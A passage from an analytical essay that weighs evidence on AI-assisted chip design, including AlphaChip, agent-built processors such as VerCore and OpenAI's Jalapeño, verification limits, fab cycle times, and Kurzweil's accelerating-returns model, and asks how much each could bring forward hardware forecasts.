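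Markov suggests that Google may be using AlphaChip on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, where an inferior layout does little harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and their engineers took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts. That is a fair reason to think the layouts are good enough for production, but it does not show that they are better than what the best commercial software would have produced. Only the blind study of 2020 tested that directly, and it was run by Google and is unpublished.

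Other comparisons have produced results similar to those of the San Diego tests. Markov cites a 2024 study from China that tested seven placement methods on 20 circuits, in which the machine-learning methods did worse than conventional optimisers. On present evidence, AlphaChip works, but conventional software usually does better.

### Commercial optimisers and smaller circuits

Synopsys and Cadence sell broader AI tools, which try many ways of carrying out placement and routing and learn from earlier runs which ones give the best combination of power, speed and area. Engineers still decide what to build and what to aim for. According to Tom's Hardware, both companies announced in 2023 and 2024 that customers had completed hundreds of chip designs with such tools. These counts come from the vendors and show that customers find the tools useful, but they don't measure how much better the chips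 are. The licence terms that kept Google from naming its rivals also make independent measurements scarce.

AI can also improve circuits before anyone places them. OpenAI says that AI-assisted versions of three arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño beat human designs, by 56% for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers and by 21% and 10% for the other two. It reports smaller gains for larger units, with area falling by 10% in the units that multiply matrices and by 8% in another type of processing unit. The saving on a whole chip would be smaller still unless the rest of the chip improved as much.

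In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made a modest improvement of this kind. The system uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps the ones that test best. It rewrote the RTL of an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication to remove unneeded bits. TPU engineers confirmed that the new version gave correct results, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. Google did not say how much area or power the change saved. According to its technical paper, the synthesis software had independently found the same saving.

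## Can AI agents design a whole chip?

AI agents can take a small processor from a written specification to a finished layout in hours, but nobody has yet shown that they can do the same for a leading accelerator. Engineers designed OpenAI's Jalapeño, the strongest example that has been fabricated, using AI for parts of the job.

### How an agent works through a design

A language-model agent is a program that lets the model issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next. For a chip, the work goes roughly like this:

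1. The agent reads the specification, then writes the RTL and a set of tests.
2. It runs a simulator, which reports where the circuit's outputs differ from the expected ones.
3. It looks for the cause, edits the code and repeats the tests until they pass.
4. It runs the EDA tools for synthesis, placement and routing, and reads their report on which signals arrive too late.
5. It changes the RTL to speed up those signals, then goes back to the tests, because the change may have introduced a bug.

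The agent therefore operates the existing design software rather than replacing it. The Finnish trade site etn.fi, in *Voiko piirin suunnitella kokonaan tekoälyllä?*, finds one startup's claims most believable if they mean that AI controls the tools Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens already sell.

Until recently, people had to run much of this loop. In 2023, Hammond Pearce of New York University wrote a small 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4, and a fab made it, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully fabricated*. The processor was one block of a larger chip, and GPT-4 did only some of the design steps. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) still relied on engineers to guide an agent through debugging and synthesizing two simple processors.

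### Verkor's twelve-hour processor

The best-documented case of an agent working alone comes from the startup Verkor. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the company's agent designed a processor called VerCore after being given a 219-word document. The document specified a core that runs the basic 32-bit instructions of RISC-V, an open standard for processors, and can also multiply. The core had to process instructions in five stages and average at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, with a target speed of 1.6 GHz. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a RISC-V simulator that supplies the correct result of every instruction.

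The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, tracing multiplications through the pipeline cycle by cycle. It then wrote and tested each module, joined the modules, and ran the same programs on the simulated VerCore and on Spike. In one early run, VerCore stored a value in the wrong register. The agent wrote a script to search the record of the circuit's signals and found that, after a jump, the processor still executed an instruction it should have discarded.

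Once the tests passed, the agent worked on speed. It took several versions through to layout. Some lost one clock cycle at a branch in the program and others lost two, and the agent concluded that the version that lost one was fast enough. It also added an efficient multiplier that the document did not require.

After 12 hours, the best version reached 1.48 GHz, 8% short of the target. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test of small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare this performance to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. That Celeron ran at 1.2 GHz, so VerCore does about a fifth less work per cycle. The researchers stopped the agent after a certain number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, though it could have continued. They say a chip-design agent must be able to keep making progress over many tens of billions of tokens.

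All these results come from software. No fab has made VerCore, according to daily.dev. None could make this layout, because the agent designed it for ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The paper's title calls the processor Linux-capable, but the tests in the paper used smaller programs such as CoreMark.

An earlier machine-designed processor went further in this respect. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a manufactured RISC-V processor that ran Linux and was about as fast as Intel's 80486SX. The researchers' program produced the circuit in under five hours by learning from examples of inputs and outputs, while a human design took about 5,000 working hours. VerCore is new in that general-purpose language models designed it from a written request.

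Hsu reports a similar result in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*. Using an agent on a single workstation with an ordinary consumer subscription, he took a slightly simpler RISC-V core to 1.55 GHz on the same academic process. This makes Verkor's claim more credible, but it also suggests the task is no longer very hard.

Krishna and colleagues still expect experienced architects to guide such systems. Their agent sometimes reasoned about RTL as if its lines ran one after another, as in software, although the parts of a circuit all work at once. It once concluded that fewer lines of code would make the chip faster. When a version was too slow, it started to rebuild the whole pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. It eventually corrected these mistakes using the timing reports. A vague request was a bigger problem, because no report would reveal it. When the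 request left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor, so some of the expertise was in the 219-word request itself.

### Architect Labs' Redwood and Frostbite

Companies made larger claims in 2026, with very different amounts of evidence:

| Company | Made in silicon | Checked by outsiders | Only announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect Labs (Redwood, an accelerator) | no, runs on a reconfigurable chip | no published tests | speed and power of the finished chip, manufacture by TSMC |
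| Architect Labs (Frostbite, a processor) | no, simulated | no published tests | trial on a reconfigurable chip |
| OpenAI (Jalapeño, an accelerator) | yes, engineering samples | analysts watched some benchmark runs | first use by the end of 2026, larger volumes in 2027 |
| Ricursive Intelligence | no chip of its own | no published tests of chip design | design of a chip in a week |

In August, Architect Labs claimed that AI had designed almost all of Redwood. According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and the company's AI system produced the rest in under two weeks, including the RTL, the tests and the software. *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the design still runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, rather than on a chip of its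 own.

On that FPGA, Redwood is slower than the Nvidia product it is supposed to beat. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Redwood produced 12.1 tokens a second running a small language model, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and drones, produced 28. Architect Labs projects that an 8-nanometre version would produce 49, using about half the Jetson's power. That is four times the measured speed, roughly what Redwood would reach if its clock rose from 250 MHz to 1 GHz and its memory speed rose in proportion. The projection is plausible, but Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, is right to call the project "a prototype and a projection". Even if the projection is accurate, Redwood would have beaten a low-power device for robots, a much easier target than a data-centre accelerator.

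Frostbite, which followed in November, is more original. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the agents devised a new instruction set, in which a program is a graph and the processor can rewrite many parts of it at once. In simulation, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an existing processor core. Architect Labs had used 10 of the 25 test programs to tune the design. On the other 15, Frostbite did 3.83 times as much work per watt, with a range of 1.15 to 23 times. Reporting those 15 separately was good practice, but the company won't name the existing core, which executes instructions strictly in order, unlike the fastest processors.

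Frostbite's development also shows how early estimates can be wrong. The team deleted the agents' first 141-page design document because many of its numbers were physically impossible. The clock speed later fell from 800 MHz after synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout. Redwood has not yet gone through this part of the process.

### What AI did for Jalapeño

Jalapeño, an accelerator for running trained models, is already operating at 1.70 GHz in OpenAI's labs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that on three publicly available models it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. For *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), Shan, Xie and Nanos watched benchmark runs in the lab and confirmed that the models answered as accurately as on Nvidia's chips,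 but OpenAI supplied all the figures and the analysts did not run their full set of tests. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin the fairer comparison, and against it Jalapeño did more work per megawatt but about the same amount per dollar.

The chip seems very good, but it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. In an announcement quoted in Engadget's *Jalapeño is the first AI chip from OpenAI and Broadcom*, OpenAI said only that its models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process", and it also credited its engineers and the chip company Broadcom. The most specific claims are the area savings of 8% and 10% described earlier. Shan and colleagues add that the AI-assisted blocks were faster and used less power than the initial ones, though OpenAI did not give the exact test conditions. Engineers normally improve on their first versions too, so AI may deserve only part of the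 credit.

The schedule is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI counts nine months, starting from the initial design, while Shan and colleagues count about 16, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. They take the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a strong team. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. Krishna and colleagues say that a leading-edge chip normally takes 18 to 36 months to reach the market. If OpenAI starts using Jalapeño at the end of 2026 as planned, the chip will have taken about 30 months from the first hiring, which is within that range.

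AI's contribution to the software is easier to measure. OpenAI's engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to get three models outside the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. This work makes a finished chip more useful sooner, but it does not show that an agent could have designed the chip.

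### Ricursive Intelligence

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 and raised $335 million within a few months. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) promised to use AI at "every stage" of chip design. In October 2026, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie said that if a design took a week instead of six months to two years, companies could afford custom chips for uses that cannot justify one today. She and Mirhoseini plan to optimise the whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks, as engineers usually do.

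In *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, the Swedish trade site etn.se describes a narrower Ricursive product that takes over once the RTL and verification are finished, and speeds up synthesis, placement, routing and the final checks. If so, even a perfect product would leave most of the schedule unchanged, because the earlier steps take longer.

The company has published little evidence of how well its system designs chips. In January, CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted that it had no commercial chip and no public benchmarks. In November, Ricursive released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the language model behind its design platform. The Turkish site DonanımHaber reports in *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* that the model has 65 billion parameters and cost $32 million. According to Ricursive,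 the model scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks with many steps, just ahead of an American open model almost eight times its size. That skill is useful to an agent that operates EDA tools, but the test does not involve designing chips.

### Why verification is the hard part

A software company can correct a bug after release, but a chip company has to pay for another tape-out, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. Krishna and colleagues report that verification is often estimated at more than half of total spending on a chip.

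Engineers can't test a chip on every possible input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. The behaviour of a whole processor also depends on earlier instructions. Engineers therefore choose a sample of tests and measure its coverage, the share of the code and of the planned situations that the tests reach. Architect Labs says that every block of Redwood reached 95% coverage. Coverage shows that a test exercised part of the circuit, but the test's expected answer could still be wrong.

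Verkor's agent could get the right answers from Spike, which other people had written and used for years. A new accelerator has no such independent reference. If one AI system writes the design, the reference model and the tests, it may misread the specification the same way in all three, and the faulty design will then pass the tests.

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem by proving mathematically that a circuit meets its specification for every input. AI seems to be making such proofs much easier to produce. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that the formal checks of that processor's 31 blocks used more than 800,000 lines of generated code. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who directed a group of agents on evenings and weekends and went from nothing to a formally verified design on a shared manufacturing run in five weeks. But a proof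 covers only the properties someone specified, and blocks that are correct separately can still fail together. The survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists reliable reference answers and rigorous checks of the AI's own output among the unsolved problems.

Benchmarks of hardware design have the same weakness, because someone must supply correct tests or a correct design to grade against. They have also had to cover larger designs as claims about AI agents have grown. VerilogEval (2023) tests whether a model can write RTL, while *SLDB* (2025) covers whole systems-on-chip, which combine processors, accelerators and memory. A chip company could learn little from a high score on RTL writing about whether to trust an agent with a whole system-on-chip.

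### From a small processor to a leading accelerator

VerCore is an especially favourable test because its design is familiar. Textbooks teach the five-stage pipeline, and a language model can learn from many open-source versions. Krishna and colleagues say their agent essentially rediscovered part of the original MIPS processor, a design from the 1980s.

VerCore is also tiny, covering 0.0028 square millimetres without its caches, roughly 1/300,000 of the largest die that a fab can print. The difference in design work is smaller than that, because an accelerator repeats the same blocks many times. Jalapeño, for example, has 64 core slices, each with its own share of the memory. But its designers also had to make those slices exchange data quickly, connect up to 2,048 chips, and plan for manufacturing defects. Verkor's document excluded even the caches from the task and specified only the connections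 to them.

Verkor says its agent can handle larger designs. The agent also fixed bugs and timing faults in the code of a much more complex processor, which has 13 pipeline stages and runs instructions out of order. However, repairing an existing design is easier than creating one. Verkor also says that experienced architects must operate the agent to get good results. It still expects teams with such agents to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months.

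The hardest decisions about an accelerator come before anyone writes RTL. OpenAI attributes Jalapeño's performance to designing the chip, memory, network and software together around the models it will run. A poor choice at this early stage can produce a chip that passes every test but performs worse than its rivals, and the designers may not find out until they run real workloads on it. The chip Architect Labs plans to make with TSMC would be the first chance to see how well the company's AI's decisions work in a manufactured chip.

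## How far would faster design and fabrication bring the date forward?

Faster design and fabrication would probably bring forward the date when hardware matches the brain by a few years. A design tool that made every chip 30% better would bring that date forward by nine months. If design supplies half of the growth in computing power and AI doubled the pace of design from 2030, a date of 2045 would become 2040. A slowdown in process technology could cancel that gain, and fabs would still need months to make each wafer.

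### How to turn a gain into years

A one-off improvement multiplies a machine's speed by some factor g. It brings the crossing date forward by the time the trend would have taken to deliver the same improvement:

years gained = D × log₂(g)

With a doubling time D of two years, a chip that is 30% better is 0.38 doublings ahead of the trend, or about nine months. If the tool also makes every later chip 30% better, the gain is still nine months, because each chip is ahead of the old trend by the same amount. Gaining another nine months would require the tool itself to improve.

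A shorter design cycle also gives a one-off gain. Suppose a company cuts its chip design time from three years to one. A chip due in 2033 can then arrive in 2031, and one due in 2035 can arrive in 2033, but the interval between generations stays the same. The gain is less than two years if a chip needs a manufacturing process or a type of memory that is not ready yet. Shorter cycles could also raise the growth rate if designers learned from each chip before starting the next and found enough new ideas for the extra generations.

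A faster growth rate can bring the date forward much more, because the time saved increases with the length of the wait. If computing power grew twice as fast from 2030, the 15 years of progress between 2030 and 2045 would take seven and a half, and the date would move to mid-2037. If hardware were instead due to match the brain in 2036, the date would move by only three years, to 2033.

### How much of the progress comes from design?

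AI design tools can speed up only the part of progress that comes from design. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has estimated how much design contributed to the gains in his company's GPUs. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) splits a 1,000-fold gain in the speed of a single chip over ten years into four causes. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the record to 5,000-fold over twelve years. The gains from each cause multiply together, so the last column gives each cause's share of the doublings.

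| Cause | Ten years, 1,000× | Twelve years, 5,000× | Share of the 5,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Two dies in place of one | – | 2× | 8% |

Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explains why complex instructions helped so much. Fetching and decoding one instruction, along with the numbers it needs, takes about 30 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). On Nvidia's older chips, each instruction performed one multiplication and one addition, which together used only 1.5 picojoules. A tensor core instruction performs 128 operations, so the same 30 picojoules of overhead accompanies 110 picojoules of useful arithmetic.

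By this account, process technology supplied only an eighth of the growth. Other ways of counting change the split among the remaining causes. For the ten-year record, The Next Platform credits architecture with a factor of 100 and number formats with a factor of 4, because cutting numbers from 32 bits to 8 makes them a quarter as long. Dally credits number formats with a factor of 16, because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits.

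Dally's figure for process technology is probably too low. He measures it by performance per watt, which rose threefold between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre generations. But smaller transistors also let designers fit more circuits on a die. A Blackwell die has five times as many transistors as the Volta GPU of 2017. Dally counts tensor cores under complex instructions, but designers needed transistors to build them. Liu and Wong of TSMC say that transistor technology made the advances in software, architecture and circuit design possible. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 4,000 processors and found that transistor scaling was still critical, though architecture was becoming more important. It also found that GPUs had gained speed from larger dies and higher power.

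The crossing dates in earlier sections assume 16-bit numbers and no sparsity. Without the gains from number format and sparsity, the improvement Dally recorded falls from 5,000-fold to 75-fold, and process technology's share of it doubles to 25%.

Process technology has a larger share in two other comparisons. It accounts for 35% of the roughly threefold gain from Nvidia's A100 to the H100 if credited only with the denser transistors, and 65% if also credited with the higher clock speed.

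TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its A14 process, due in 2028, will use 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed. If A14 arrives three years after N2, which entered volume production in late 2025, process technology alone would double efficiency every six to seven years. Chip efficiency as a whole has doubled every 2 to 2.7 years. If that continues, process technology would supply 28% to 46% of the growth.

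| Evidence | Share of growth from process technology |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain, all causes | 13% |
| The same gain at a fixed number format, without sparsity | 25% |
| TSMC's step from N2 to A14, compared with the efficiency trend | 28–46% |
| Nvidia's A100 to H100 | 35–65% |

It is therefore reasonable to assume that design accounts for half of the growth, though its share may have been slightly higher over the past decade.

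### What faster design does to 2045

Let s be design's share of the growth and k the factor by which automation speeds design up. The growth rate is then multiplied by

1 + s × (k − 1)

If design supplies half the growth and automation doubles the pace of design improvements, overall growth becomes 1.5 times as fast. The 15 years from 2030 to 2045 then shrink to ten, which moves the forecast date to 2040. The table also shows what happens if process technology slows at the same time.

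| From 2030 | Growth rate (present trend = 1) | 2045 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All growth doubles | 2 | mid-2037 |
| Design half doubles | 1.5 | 2040 |
| Design half doubles, process half slows to half its pace | 1.25 | 2042 |
| Design half doubles, process half stops | 1 | 2045 |
| Design half stays the same, process half stops | 0.5 | 2060 |

Automated design may therefore keep the old dates achievable. It would prevent the 15-year delay to the 2045 date that the end of progress in process technology would otherwise cause.

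The 2040 case would also require large gains from both design and process technology. With a two-year doubling time, the progress expected between 2030 and 2045 is 7.5 doublings, or a factor of 181. To reach that by 2040, design would have to contribute a factor of 32 and process technology a factor of 5.7. Imec's roadmap projects only a 3.2-fold increase in logic density over 12 years. Dally expected about another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but part of that gain will come before 2030.

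More complex instructions can save little additional energy. Dally puts the overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs at 11%, so eliminating it would only slightly reduce the energy used for arithmetic. Nvidia has built a small test chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about ten times the H100's figure in Dally's slides. But the test chip's figure is for 4-bit numbers and the H100's is for 8-bit ones, and the test chip reaches its best efficiency at a very low voltage, where circuits run slowly. A tool that searches existing kinds of design faster would reach these limits sooner. To keep growth at 1.5 times the present rate for ten years, AI would have to find new kinds of improvement.

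### The case for many specialised chips

Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, a researcher at Nvidia, estimates in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) that a well-funded company seriously considers only 50 to 100 architectures per generation. He proposes a system in which language models suggest 10,000 candidates a week, and increasingly detailed checks, from basic reasoning to full simulation, reduce them to one or two. He expects this to cut the time for designing an architecture from more than ten months to a few weeks.

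His best example of what people miss is that chip companies kept selling one design for both stages of running a language model. Reading a prompt mostly needs fast arithmetic, while writing the answer mostly needs fast memory. Separate designs could have delivered 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput. At a two-year doubling time, that single idea equals 1.7 to 2.6 years of progress, although the gain comes only once.

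To test whether AI could have such ideas, Sankaralingam took 95 recent research papers and had a language model extract the problem each one addressed, without the solution. Another model then made five attempts at each problem. A third judged 471 of the 475 proposals viable and found that 232 matched the published solution. This is impressive, but the judge was a language model, and the paper gives the success rate as 95% when 471 out of 475 is 99%. Researchers had also already recognised every problem as important and solvable. Sankaralingam agrees that choosing the problem is now the hard part.

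Cheaper design would matter most for chips that sell in small numbers. Dally says a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years to design. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that is $900 million, less than 1% of what buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. Free design would barely lower the price of an accelerator that sells in the millions. But for a chip that sells 10,000 copies, the same design cost would add $90,000 to each one, and making design 100 times cheaper would cut that to $900. Companies could then afford chips designed for a single model or a single scientific problem.

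Such chips might not need the newest process. *Defying Moore*, which Sankaralingam co-wrote, models how much an AI chip gains when its designers move it to smaller transistors:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share limited by memory ÷ memory speedup + share limited by arithmetic ÷ arithmetic speedup + share limited by delays ÷ delay speedup)

In the study, arithmetic takes 64% of a language model's running time, memory 26% and delays 10%. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster and shortens the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but leaves memory speed unchanged. The overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.038), or 2.9, whereas three process generations would once have been expected to give a speedup of eight. Even infinitely fast arithmetic with no delays would make the model only 3.8 times faster, because memory would still take as long as before.

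The study concludes that a specialised 12-nanometre chip could outperform Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and 5-nanometre H100. Sankaralingam adds that companies can try out ideas faster on the older process, because a tape-out cycle takes 3 to 4 months instead of 6 to 9, and that several manufacturers have spare capacity for it.

This is a good argument for more variety in chips, but a weaker one for earlier crossing dates. A specialised chip made at 3 nanometres would still be up to 2.9 times as fast as the same design at 12, so choosing the older process gives up about three years of progress. The memory limit also reduces the gain from AI-designed circuits. If AI doubled the speed of arithmetic and nothing else, a language model that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic would run only 1.5 times as fast.

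No one can design a chip for a brain-like program until the program exists. *Defying Moore* based its model on familiar AI workloads. Dally prefers programmable GPUs because AI algorithms keep changing, and a chip built too closely around one algorithm can become useless when a better one replaces it.

### How a fab makes a wafer

After tape-out, the design goes to a fab, which builds dozens of large processors at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The fab builds up each wafer in layers, and for a typical layer it repeats these steps:

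1. A machine deposits a thin film of material.
2. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography scanner shines light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern.
4. A developer washes away part of the coating, and an etching machine removes the film underneath the gaps.
5. Other machines strip off the remaining coating and polish the surface flat for the next layer.

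Making a leading chip takes 50 to 100 mask layers and more than 1,000 steps, according to Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*. The fab then tests the wafer. Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* describes how workers and machines cut out the good chips, attach tiny solder bumps and package the chips so they can connect to a circuit board.

All this takes months, mostly because wafers spend so much time waiting. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* explains that wafers usually move through the fab in lots of 25, and that the total time has increased with each process generation. A discussion on the industry forum SemiWiki quotes Leachman, a researcher at Berkeley, who says a scanner may need only a minute per wafer, yet 45 minutes can pass before a robot takes the lot away. One participant thinks the actual processing of a logic chip may take only about 24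 hours in total.

Another SemiWiki thread gives a rule of thumb of 1.5 to 2 days per mask layer, or 75 to 200 days for 50 to 100 layers. Silicon Forward's *The Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing Process* cites similar figures from the chipmaker Renesas, with 16 to 18 weeks for the wafer and another 8 to 10 for packaging and testing. These figures are informal or second-hand, but they are consistent with a finished chip taking about half a year.

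Better scheduling could remove much of the waiting. The Japanese company Rapidus promises to make urgent 2-nanometre lots in 15 days, according to Bits&Chips' *Rapidus bets on ultra fast cycle time at 2nm*, but it has not started mass production. Keeping that promise would save about 100 days on each chip compared with the Renesas figure, and would bring a crossing date forward by the same amount.

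The larger benefit might be that engineers learn faster. They often cannot tell whether a change to the process worked until the wafer is finished and they can measure its transistors. If each trial takes four months, they can run three a year, one after another, but they could run 24 if each took 15 days.

### Where AI helps in the fab

**Computing the masks.** The features on a chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so the light distorts the pattern. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask, the template for the pattern, in the opposite way. To do this, they use software to simulate how light passes through billions of shapes. A neural network can approximate the result much faster than a full simulation. The fab needs the masks before it can print the first wafer, so faster software saves time once per design. More accurate masks can also raise the yield,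 the share of chips that work.

**Finding defects.** AI systems examine images of the wafer for particles, broken lines and other faults. Averroes, which sells such systems, divides manufacturing into 12 stages and says eight include a visual inspection. A defect missed at one inspection costs roughly ten times as much to catch at the next. The cause can be hard to trace, because a flaw in the original silicon crystal may show up only when the finished circuit fails an electrical test.

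Each machine in a chip factory has many settings, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow, and its behaviour drifts as parts wear out. A model trained on sensor readings can predict when a machine will go off target and suggest a correction before it ruins a batch of wafers.

In the search for transistor materials, a model can predict the properties of far more compounds than a laboratory could make. Researchers still have to produce the promising ones, build transistors from them and find a way to make billions of those transistors reliably.

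Fabs keep their yields secret, so outsiders have little way to check how much AI has improved any of these tasks. In April 2026, TSMC attributed part of its rising profit margin to productivity gains, but that does not show how much AI contributed.

The most AI could gain by improving yield is easier to estimate. If 70% of the large dies on a wafer work, perfect yield would give 43% more chips per wafer. If buyers received the whole saving, $1,000 or $2.6 million of hardware would match the brain about a year earlier, at a two-year doubling time. The date for a single accelerator would not change, because higher yield makes chips cheaper without making them faster.

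New materials could help more, because they might keep process technology improving after silicon reaches its limits, but they would also take the longest. *Intelligent Computing* (2022) says that a transistor usually takes about ten years to get from a laboratory prototype to general manufacturing. If AI found a better material in 2030, the material would reach ordinary chips in about 2040, unless AI also shortened its development.

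### Delays that software does not remove

A fab has to qualify a new process before selling chips made with it. Engineers make test chips, raise the yield over many lots, and run samples at high temperature and voltage for weeks to check that they will last. AI can choose better experiments and interpret the results, but it can't reduce weeks of aging to a few hours. TSMC said in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that more complex processes now require it to start working with customers at least two to three years in advance.

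New capacity takes even longer. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and one or two more to reach full production. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was finished by January 2026, but the company still had to install the equipment and, even on an accelerated schedule, did not expect volume production until the second half of 2027. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecasts tight supply for the next three years.

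TSMC can add some capacity sooner by converting older production lines, as it is doing with 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan. But it says each unit of N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than N3 capacity, and that A14 will cost more again. Higher manufacturing costs could offset some of the savings from better design.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that existing fabs can start printing a better chip design within weeks. It would then take about a year to make as many of the new chips as there are AI chips already in use, since Nvidia's AI chip sales have doubled roughly every year.

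| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| From RTL to a working chip (*Defying Moore*) | about 18 months |
| Making, packaging and testing a chip (Renesas) | 24–28 weeks |
| Producing as many new chips as are already in use (Davidson and colleagues) | about 12 months |
| Moving from N2 to A14 (TSMC) | about 3 years |
| Building a fab and reaching full production (Wei) | 3–5 years |
| Taking a new transistor from laboratory to general manufacturing (*Intelligent Computing*) | about 10 years |

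These delays are the basis of the bottleneck objection, which is that speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps take up most of the remaining time. Suppose a chip takes 30 months to design and six to make. If AI cut the design time to one month, the whole cycle would shrink from 36 months to seven. A 30-fold speedup in design would therefore make the whole cycle only about five times faster.

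Sankaralingam replies that companies can avoid many of the delays by testing designs on reconfigurable chips, reusing circuits they have already verified, and manufacturing on older processes with spare capacity. These methods would help a company release a specialised chip quickly, but they would not make the chip's transistors smaller. Davidson and colleagues point out that research on chip technology needs physical experiments, which makes it harder to automate than software.

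The effect of the delays depends on the machine. The date for a single accelerator depends on when the first working chip comes back from the fab, while the date for $1,000 of hardware also depends on when chips become plentiful enough for prices to fall. The largest machine needs hundreds of thousands of chips and a data centre to house them, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

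## Could chips that help design chips speed up their own progress?

They could, if AI did enough of the research. In the past, each doubling of research effort eventually doubled the number of transistors on a chip about five times, which is more than a self-accelerating loop needs. But AI still does only part of the work of improving chips, and nobody has measured how much. The loop in AI software is faster, and a rough estimate from 2026 puts its strength at a little under 60% of what it would need to keep accelerating by itself.

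### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires progress to speed up. He set out his reasons in an appendix to his book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), using two variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

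V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The c's are constants. Substituting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

This gives a constant doubling time, which is too slow for 2045. Kurzweil therefore added N, the resources that the world devotes to computing. He assumed that N also grows exponentially (N = c₃e^(c₄t)) and that knowledge grows in proportion to both resources and computing power (dW/dt = c₂NV). The solution is a double exponential:

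W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, so it is proportional to spending. If spending doubles every five years, the doubling time of computing power halves every five years, from two years to one and then to six months.

All the acceleration in this model comes from growth in spending (N). If N stops growing, computing power goes back to doubling at a constant rate. The model also assumes that computers do the research, although people did most of it in 2005.

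Progress since 2005 has been slower than the model predicted. The appendix fits a double-exponential curve to twentieth-century data. On that curve, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2023 and all of humanity's in 2049, and the doubling time shrinks from about 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023. By Kurzweil's later figures, the doubling time over those years averaged 16 months, even though buyers spent more and more on chips.

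Kurzweil also considered a stronger kind of growth, dW/dt = Wᵃ with a greater than 1. Under this equation, knowledge becomes infinite at a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. He rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But the economists' model produces this kind of growth when AI does all the research.

### Why chip research takes ever more effort

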